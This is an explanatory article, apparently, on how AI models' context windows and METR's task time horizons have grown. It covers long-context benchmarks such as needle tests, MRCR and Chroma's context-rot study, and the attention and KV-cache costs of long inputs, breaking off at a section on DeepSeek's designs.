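# Context Window Length and Long Software Tasks: How Far AI Models Have Come and How Their Progress Is Forecast

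## What are a context window and a time horizon?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a piece of text bit by bit. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Besides answering questions, the models now do work on a computer, especially writing and fixing software. People often use two numbers to show how fast the models are improving. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

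AI companies publish the context windows of their models as a product specification. Time horizons come mainly from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR started in 2023 and had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it computing credits but no cash.

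### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. On average, 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. Each family of models splits text differently, so the number of tokens in the same document can vary somewhat between models.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, counting both its input and what it has written so far. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text used to train the model. For each new reply, a program sends the model the whole conversation again with the latest message at the end. The window has to hold the standing instructions, the messages, any documents and images, and the reply itself, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Anthropic's servers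 reject a request if the input alone is too long, and a reply breaks off if the model reaches the limit while writing it.

Anthropic's newer models have a context window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and its older models have a window of 200,000 tokens. These are limits on how much fits in the window, and the amount a model can use well may be much smaller.

### How an agent fills its context

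An agent is a model that runs in a loop where it can use tools, such as a command line, and receive the results. The model itself can only produce text, so a second program, called the scaffold (or harness), runs any command in that text, adds the output to the record of the run, and sends the lengthened record back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on tokens or time. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds that many programmers use.

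Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The context already contains text before the request arrives. In Anthropic's illustration of a Claude Code session, the first items to load are 4,200 tokens of standing instructions, 680 tokens of notes from earlier sessions and 280 tokens about the computer and the working folder. The agent then searches the shop's code for the word "discount", and the scaffold adds every matching line to the context. Next, the agent opens the file that computes prices. Engineering Playbook's *Context Window and Token Budget*, an unofficial guide, puts a 2,000-line file at perhaps 15,000 tokens and a broad search at about the same. The agent runs the shop's automatic tests, changes a few lines and runs the tests again, but a different test fails because a second file relied on the old behaviour. The agent opens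 that file too, corrects it and runs the tests a last time.

| Step | Tokens added | Context so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up items | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Owner's request | 100 | 5,260 |
| Search of the code | 15,000 | 20,260 |
| First file | 15,000 | 35,260 |
| First test run | 3,000 | 38,260 |
| First edit | 500 | 38,760 |
| Second test run | 3,000 | 41,760 |
| Second file | 15,000 | 56,760 |
| Second edit and last test run | 3,500 | 60,260 |

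The figures for the request, the edits and the test runs are assumptions, but the proportions are typical. The model wrote about 1,000 of the 60,000 tokens. The scaffold added nearly all the rest, and Engineering Playbook also lists tool results as the largest part of an agent's context in practice. The table leaves out the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's newer models keep in the context by default. Even without that reasoning, this small repair takes up 30% of a 200,000-token window, or 6% of a one-million-token window. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive a running token count after each tool call. In Anthropic's example, 35,000 tokens have been used and 165,000 remain, which is about where the agent here stands after opening the first file.

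Text stays in the record until something removes it. A scaffold can clear old tool results. It can also replace the earlier part of the record with a summary so the run can continue, which is called compaction.

### The time horizon

Researchers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why these scores are a poor record of long-run progress. Models soon solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, and someone builds a harder one. Scores on the old and new tests aren't on the same scale, so a chart of benchmark results shows a series of short curves that can't be joined into one long trend.

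In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR set out a method that grades each task by the time a person needs for it. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* points out that this scale is convenient because any task can be placed on it. A one-second decision about a file and an eight-hour research problem can go on the same axis, and so can the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of today.

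Human task time is how long a skilled person with little prior knowledge of the project takes to complete a task. An agent's time horizon is the human task time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR runs the agent on many tasks with known human task times, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on about half of METR's two-hour tasks, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones.

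METR expanded its task set in January 2026. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and still measures difficulty by how long a task takes people.

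### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. A time horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every d months reaches H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months.

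If an agent's time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months, it will be two hours after six months, four after a year and 16 after two years. If it grew by one hour every six months instead, it would be only five hours after two years. Reaching a working month, or about 160 hours, takes a little over seven doublings. That is 3.7 years with a doubling time of six months and 2.4 years with a doubling time of four months. Forecast dates are therefore sensitive to small differences in the estimated doubling time.

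Exponential growth is hard to show on an ordinary chart. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On a chart one metre high with 12 hours at the top, GPT-3.5 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom. METR therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth appears on it as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Equal distances on this scale don't represent equal amounts of time, so the gap between one minute and two looks the same as the gap between eight hours and 16.

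### Common misreadings

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, with human time as the unit of difficulty. Many people mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own because it is given in hours. METR addresses this in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they write code faster, often write it in one go where a person would revise, and have less to look up. An agent might need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours. Running all night does not show that an agent has a long time horizon, since it may have spent the night on something a person would do in 20 minutes.

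According to METR, the 50% averages over tasks of a given length that an agent always solves, tasks it never solves and tasks it solves only some of the time. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which sort of task an agent handles well can therefore expect far better than even odds on those tasks, while a user who doesn't may choose one that the agent fails however often it tries.

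A model that succeeds only half the time is also not reliable. This is Gary Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and he is right that the time horizon at 80% success is much shorter than at 50%. METR publishes both, and they have grown at similar rates, but it does not publish a 99% time horizon. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% time horizon of zero.

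METR compares models with professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but start each task without prior context. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the same code for years would often need much less time, so an eight-hour time horizon does not represent a day's work by an established employee.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Second Thoughts gives an early example: in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle many 50-minute programming tasks but failed almost completely at visual puzzles that people solve in a few minutes.

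METR uses the word "task" only for a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into separate pieces. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has therefore done a one-hour task a thousand times, rather than one thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is not one long task either. The text is about 13 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 13 times, but an employer could divide it among a hundred readers who never speak to each other.

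### Why the two numbers are discussed together

METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. The agent in the online shop faced a mild version of this. It could make sense of the second test failure only because its own first edit was still in its context.

*Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic by Isabella He (2026), describes how tool results, reasoning and messages pile up in a long run until the agent reaches the token limit or its owner is paying for text that no longer helps. As a rough estimate, suppose that the repair in the shop, which used about 60,000 tokens, would take a skilled person an hour, and that the number of tokens grows in proportion to human task time. A 16-hour task would then produce about 960,000 tokens, nearly filling a one-million-token window. On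 this reasoning, each doubling of the time horizon would require doubling the window, and a longer window should permit longer tasks.

The idea that agents need longer context windows to finish longer tasks rests on assumptions that only measurement can check. The record of an agent's work may grow faster or more slowly than the time a human would need for the task. The agent may need its full history, or a one-page summary may work just as well. Long runs may also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the space in the context window.

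## How fast have context windows grown, and how much of them can models use?

In June 2023 OpenAI offered two versions of GPT-4, with context windows of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. In the online shop example, the smaller version would have run out of room at the first search of the code, and the larger one at the first file. Anthropic's Claude 2, released a month later, had a window of 100,000 tokens, which could have held the whole repair. The table lists advertised sizes from then on.

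| Date | Model | Developer | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8,000 and 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 10,000,000 (claimed) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 1,047,576 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 400,000 |
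| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,000,000 |

The rows up to April 2025 are based mainly on a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The sizes for the latest models come from the developers' own documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a request to that model can contain at most 922,000 tokens of input, and the remaining 128,000 are for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four current Claude models. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Google's model card gives the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon.

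New sizes usually reached customers in stages. *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, by the software developer Simon Willison, records many of the releases as they happened. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 with 128,000 tokens for general use and one million for a limited group. A month later, Anthropic said its Claude 3 models could accept more than one million tokens, but it sold them with 200,000. It opened the longer window as a public test in August 2025, at first only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit, and extended it to everyone in March 2026. The dates in the table show when a company began selling a window of a given size, which can be long after it could build one.

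Some context windows have also shrunk. OpenAI's fell from just over one million tokens with GPT-4.1 to 400,000 with GPT-5, according to the reference site ScriptByAI. It returned to about one million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a compilation of published results from that month. Google's current models have half the window Gemini 1.5 Pro had in 2024.

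In autumn 2026, the main change was in the cheaper models. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* still listed the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 200,000 tokens. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, has one million. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, also has one million, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). TecAdmin's roundup of November releases, *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), lists one million tokens for all four Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. At least one start-up still competes on context window size. Subquadratic released its Savant model on 2 December, as Dotson (2026) reported for SiliconANGLE in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

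### Growth of 30x a year, and what came after

The best-known estimate of context window growth comes from Epoch AI, which found that the longest windows had grown by about 30x a year since mid-2023. Its data cover 123 models and end in June 2025. Epoch selected every model whose window was among the ten longest at the time of its release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size over time. The slope of that line gave the 30x figure, and repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the models gave a 90% confidence interval of 10x to 50x.

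Using the ten longest context windows makes the early part of the series look lower than the state of the art, because so few models existed in mid-2023 that nearly all of them qualified. Llama 2-70B, with a 4,000-token window, counts as a frontier model in July 2023, a week after Claude 2 came out with 100,000 tokens. By 2025, a model with a 200,000-token window no longer made the list. Part of the 30x growth therefore comes from small windows dropping out of the top ten.

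The growth rate of the record context window depends heavily on which models are chosen as the start and end points. From GPT-4's 32,000 tokens to Llama 4 Scout's ten million, the record rose by a factor of 313 in 22 months, or about 24x a year. Starting from Claude 2 instead gives about 14x a year. Without Scout, the record in June 2025 was still the two million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached a year earlier, and growth since GPT-4 is about 8x a year.

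Later releases fell far below the trend. If context windows had grown 30x a year from two million tokens in May 2024, they would have reached 60 million in May 2025 and 1.8 billion in May 2026. These figures are an illustration, not Epoch's forecast. The flagship models of 2026 have windows of 1 to 1.05 million tokens, roughly 1,700 to 1,800 times smaller than the 1.8 billion, and Scout's ten million is 180 times smaller. Even growth of 10x a year, the bottom of the confidence interval, would have produced windows of 200 million tokens by May 2026.

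The straight line fitted the past data quite well, with an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for) of 0.76, but the trend ended almost as soon as the analysis was finished. Developers settled near one million tokens, partly because long contexts are expensive to run.

### Tests of usable context

Researchers test how much of its context window a model can find and use by measuring its effective context length, the input length up to which the model still reaches a given accuracy on a given test. Changing either the required accuracy or the test can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more, so both have to be stated.

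The oldest common test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence in a long document on other subjects and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one version, the document is a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the hidden sentence says that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. The tester asks for the best writing advice from the college classmate, and a model can find the answer by looking for the words "writing" and "classmate".

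Scores on this test can depend on how the model answers. When Anthropic tried Claude 2.1 on a similar test in 2023, the model found the sentence 27% of the time. The company then made the model begin its answer with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence in the context, and the score rose to 98% with the same window and document, as Willison noted at the time. Newer models get almost everything right without such help, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

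Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, adds items that are easy to confuse. For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain eight times in a very long conversation, with requests for rain riddles and snow poems in between. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth rain poem. All eight poems match "poem" and "rain", so the model has to track their order. MRCR has versions with two, four and eight such needles. An agent that has run the same tests five times faces a similar problem, because it has to base its next edit on the latest log rather than one of the four earlier ones.

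NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes the words that the question and the needle share. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make the connection while reading thousands of unrelated lines. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer can mean that the model missed the needle or that it did not know where the museum is.

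RULER, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is a set of 13 tasks that also cover aggregation and reasoning. An aggregation item might ask which words occur most often in a very long list, so the model has to take account of the whole list. The scores people usually quote are now dated. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% and GPT-4 scored 81.2%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow connections. The input is a long list of links between points with meaningless names, such as "a3f leads to 09b", and the model has to start at one point and work outwards step by step. A longer input also has more links to follow, so if a model does worse on it, the cause may be the length of the text or the extra work.

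Models are worse at noticing missing text than text that is present. AbsenceBench gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 96% on sequences of numbers but only 40% on code changes, according to results Willison reproduces. The code changes had between ten and 200 updated lines, far below the limit of any context window. AbsenceBench suggests that models struggle with this task because their attention mechanism cannot attend to words that aren't there.

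### How length alone affects accuracy

Programmers noticed the problem in daily use. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused above roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In June 2025 a user of the forum Hacker News reported that the problem began at about 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 and called it "context rot". Willison quotes both. These reports don't show whether the cause was the length of the context or the difficulty of the work, because a programmer with 100,000 tokens in the window is usually working on a harder task.

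Chroma, which makes software for retrieving information for AI models, used the name for a study that kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Its needle tests used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some worded more like the question than others. The better models found all the needles when there was little text around them. As the researchers added text, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles worded less like the question. The needle's position made no notable difference. This conflicts with the common claim, repeated in AI Central's *The million token models*, that models neglect the middle of a long text, though that claim may still hold for other tasks.

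The researchers also planted sentences that almost answer the question, such as one in which the best writing tip came from a college professor, who recommended writing every day. One such distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is probably worse for an agent that edits code, because the agent will act on it.

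In another experiment, Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, such as how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The full histories average about 113,000 tokens, and cut-down versions with only the relevant parts average about 300. All the models did clearly better on the short versions. On the tomato question, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not contain the dates, although it did. Reasoning before answering improved scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

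The simplest experiment asked models to copy a series of identical words with one odd word among them, such as "apple" repeated many times and "apples" once. The series ranged from 25 to 10,000 words. Every model copied less accurately as the series grew, and some began to insert words that were not in the original. Gemini models started doing this at about 500 to 750 words. Because the output grows along with the input in this test, some of the errors may come from writing a long text rather than reading one.

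All 18 models found the needle more easily when the researchers had shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they had left the essays intact. This result has no good explanation yet, and one might expect an out-of-place sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay.

Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells software that picks out the relevant text so that the model doesn't have to read everything. But it has published the code, and OpenAI's own results for a later model show the same decline. The study doesn't explain why accuracy falls, and the models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

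### The input length at 80% accuracy

Epoch AI tried to derive a trend from results like these that could be compared with the growth of context windows. It used two benchmarks, MRCR with two needles and Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about a story's plot. For each model, it estimated the input length at which accuracy drops to 80%. By this measure, the best models had improved by over 250x in nine months.

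The estimate starts from the assumption that a model loses a constant number of percentage points each time the input doubles. If accuracy at length L is a − b × log₂(L), then it reaches 80% at

L₈₀ = 2^((a − 80)/b).

The length at which a model's score falls to 80% becomes a less precise measure as models get better at handling long inputs. Suppose a model scores 92% at 1,000 tokens and loses two points with each doubling, so that it reaches 80% at 64,000 tokens. If measurement error lowered its score by three points at every length, it would reach 80% at about 22,600 tokens. A weaker model that starts at the same score but loses six points with each doubling reaches 80% at 4,000 tokens, or at about 2,800 with the same error. The error reduces the weaker model's result by a factor of 1.4 and the stronger model's by a factor of 2.8.

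Two other steps add uncertainty. Many models had a result on only one of the two benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing result from the other, although the two are weakly correlated (R² of 0.37). Fiction.liveBench also stops at 192,000 tokens, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate for the few models that still scored above 80% at that length.

The entries for successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much this can matter.

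| Version label | Date in the table | Input length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental 03-25 | 25 March 2025 | 122,505 |
| Preview 03-25 | 9 April 2025 | 13,643 |
| Preview 05-06 | 6 May 2025 | 25,747 |
| Preview 06-05 | 5 June 2025 | 876,930 |

The value falls by a factor of nine in two weeks, then nearly doubles, and then rises by a factor of 34 in a month. The first two versions carry the same label. If they are the same model, the ninefold difference is measurement error, and an error of only about six points would produce it in a model that loses two points per doubling. Google may have changed the model between versions, but it is hard to believe that its ability to use long texts fell that far and then grew 34-fold.

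The last entry strongly affects the trend. The longest value rose from 6,855 tokens in September 2024, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, to 141,892 in May 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 21x increase. Including the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro raises the increase to 128x. The figure of over 250x corresponds to the fitted line, which rises by 3,000x a year, or about 260x over the 254 days of data. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 200x to 20,000x a year and says the rate is difficult to characterize precisely.

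The direction of the trend is much more certain than its speed. No model in the table exceeds 20,000 tokens in 2024, and by June 2025 models from both Google and OpenAI are above 120,000. At least part of the gain seems to come from reasoning. Some models have separate entries with a label that appears to mean they were allowed 8,000 reasoning tokens. In those entries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from 2,341 to 11,250 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18,442 to 141,892.

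The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 877,000 tokens on the easier tests, but when MRCR has eight needles, it stays above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting. Llama 4 Scout has the longest window of all but reaches 464 tokens on Epoch's measure.

### Scores in 2026

The windows of the leading models stayed close to one million tokens after mid-2025, but the models became much better at using them. Developers have mostly moved to a second version of MRCR with eight needles. On that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% at one million tokens in June 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% in September. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.0% in February 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* brings together the results of the leading models of early 2026:

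| Model | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.9% | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 79.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |

The GPT-5.4 scores are averages over the ranges 64,000–128,000, 128,000–256,000 and 512,000–1,000,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the three companies' models scored nearly the same, but at one million the best score was almost three times the worst.

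Small differences in this table mean little. Sonnet 4.6 appears to do better at 256,000 tokens than at half that length, almost certainly because the table combines tests run under different settings. Anthropic let its models reason as long as possible, while an independent site used the same settings for every model. GPT-5.2 has three published scores at around 256,000 tokens, 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0%, depending on who ran the test and how they averaged the results. For Opus 4.6 at one million tokens, AI Central lists 78.3% instead of 76.0%. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at that length is far too large to come from such differences.

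A model can also look better than it is when its test leaves out longer inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 77.0% on the longest inputs in its published results, which stopped at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored about the same up to that length, but OpenAI also tested it on longer inputs, where its score dropped to 57.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and to 36.6% beyond 512,000.

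These results also show that a model's effective context length depends on the accuracy required. GPT-5.4 falls below 80% accuracy at around 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window, and below 50% at roughly 500,000, about half its window. *Long Context Benchmarks* repeats a rule of thumb that models can effectively use 60% to 70% of the advertised window. For GPT-5.4 on this test, that holds only if accuracy below 50% is acceptable.

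All of these scores are from the first months of 2026, and November's models would probably score higher at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks between 256,000 and one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% at one million tokens on an easier GraphWalks task, finding the points that lead directly to a given one, and about 40% on the harder task of working outwards step by step. If Google's figure includes the harder task, the improvement within nine months is very large. However, Google tested its own model, and the figure is an average over the whole range, so the score at one million tokens could be lower.

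## What makes long contexts expensive, and how has the cost been cut?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that can use all the earlier tokens when processing each token. Attention, the operation that makes this possible, accounts for most of the extra computing time and memory that a long context requires. It uses computing time while the model reads a text, and memory for as long as the model keeps working with that text.

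### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, every token gets three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the layer multiplies its query q with the key k of each token s up to that point. The result is a score for how relevant s is to t. The layer then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

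w(t, s) = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all tokens up to t. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. When the agent in the online shop reads the second test failure, a high weight on its first edit carries information about that edit into the output.

Each layer repeats this in several parallel units called heads. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024 whose design is public, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. In every head, the first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2. The 60,000 tokens of the shop repair therefore need 1.8 billion comparisons per head, and a million tokens need 500 billion, which is 278 times as many for a text 17 times as long. Writing one more token takes far fewer comparisons, because the model only has to compare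 the new token with the n tokens before it.

Attention accounts for little of a model's computation in short texts, but its share rises with length because the rest of the work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For each token, Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for its 70 billion parameters, plus about 2.6 million for attention to each token already in the context. The two amounts are equal at around 53,000 tokens. At one million, attention takes 19 times as many operations as everything else.

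A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion operations a second, would take about four seconds to process 60,000 tokens. A million tokens would take seven and a half minutes if they fit in the model's window, which holds 128,000. The assumed chip speed is roughly the rate Meta reports for training its largest Llama 3 model.

### The KV cache

To write each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Computing them again every time would be very wasteful, so the model stores them in the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

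2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 80 layers and eight key-value heads for the 70B model, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a head dimension of 128. Each token has both a key and a value, so at two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 328 GB.

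Every user of a server needs a separate cache. A server with eight 80 GB H100 chips has 640 GB of memory. The model's parameters take up 140 GB, which leaves at most 500 GB for caches.

| Tokens in context | Cache per user | Users the server can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | 190 |
| 60,000 | 19.7 GB | 25 |
| 128,000 | 41.9 GB | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 1 |

Long contexts also slow the server down. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the user's whole cache from memory, and *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) explains that past a few thousand tokens this traffic usually limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The chips also have to fetch the parameters, but one fetch serves all users. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB a second, so the server in the table could write at most about 1,060 tokens a second in total for 25 users with 60,000 tokens of context each, but only 57 a second for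 one user with a million.

Even small models need a lot of memory for long contexts. Willison noted in January 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M needed at least 120 GB of memory to process a million tokens, although its parameters take up only about 14 GB at two bytes each.

### Smaller cache entries and shorter views

The 328 GB already reflect one saving. Llama 3.1 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of the 64 heads had its own set, the cache for a million tokens would be eight times larger, or 2.6 TB. Sharing reduces variety, because eight heads that might have picked up different features of a token now use the same keys and values.

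Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores a single compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which all the heads derive their keys and values. For the model Ring-2.5-1T, *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) estimates that this reduces storage roughly 4.5x compared with grouped-query attention. The compression limits how much information the heads have about each token and requires some extra arithmetic. Neither multi-head latent attention nor grouped-query attention reduces the number of comparisons.

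A sliding window reduces both memory use and the number of comparisons, because a layer attends only to the most recent tokens and can drop the rest from its cache. DeepSeek's current models use a window of 128 tokens. A layer can still get some older information indirectly, because each token in the window already carries information from the 128 tokens before it in the layer below. Across 40 layers, information could in theory travel about 5,000 tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the actual distance is much shorter. In the shop repair, even 5,000 tokens would cover only a third of one file. Developers therefore combine sliding windows with another way to access older text.

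### Sparse attention

Usually, only a few earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. Sparse attention uses a small amount of computation to estimate which ones matter, then skips the rest. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token input, that is about one-sixtieth of the tokens that full attention would use.

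The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one. Each comparison takes much less computation, but according to *IndexCache* (2026), together they become a significant part of attention's total computation when the context is long. Sparse attention also doesn't shrink the cache, because any earlier token might be needed later. If the indexer gives a low score to an important line of code, the layer can't use that line.

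DeepSeek tested whether sparse attention reduces accuracy by comparing the sparse model with V3.1-Terminus, the model it was trained from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports no substantial loss on short or long tasks, and the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long texts. The comparison mostly isolates the effect of sparse attention, since the two models otherwise had the same design and went through the same final training. However, before that final training, the sparse model trained on another 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

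### Linear attention and mixtures

Linear attention removes the growing cache. Each head keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called its state, and updates it with every token. Memory use stays the same however long the text gets, and reading time grows in proportion to its length.

Models with linear attention are worse at recalling exact items because their fixed state can't hold every detail of a long text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested this with inputs of only 2,000 tokens. On one of its harder needle tests, a model with ordinary attention scored between 89% and 99%, depending on the setting. A model with Kimi Delta Attention, a recent form of linear attention, scored between 2% and 79%. The paper's best variant scored between 18% and 100%.

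For this reason, developers usually keep some layers with full attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one full-attention layer for every three linear layers. Only a quarter of its layers have a growing cache, so the cache is 75% smaller. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at one million tokens Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds to write a token, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a model with latent attention in every layer. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists Kimi Linear as more accurate than full attention, but says it needs the full-attention layers to carry information across the whole text. Those layers still get slower as the context grows.

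Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that it needs about 24 GiB of cache for a million tokens, 107 times less than the 2.5 TiB needed by an ordinary stack of the same depth and width. Two inputs to this estimate are assumptions because Moonshot has not published them. Linear attention reduces the cache by a factor of 3.9, since only 24 of the 93 layers keep one, and latent compression in those 24 layers accounts for the remaining factor of about 28.

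The benefits appear only in longer contexts. By the same estimate, K3's fixed states take up more memory than its cache in contexts shorter than about 8,000 tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens.

### DeepSeek's combined designs

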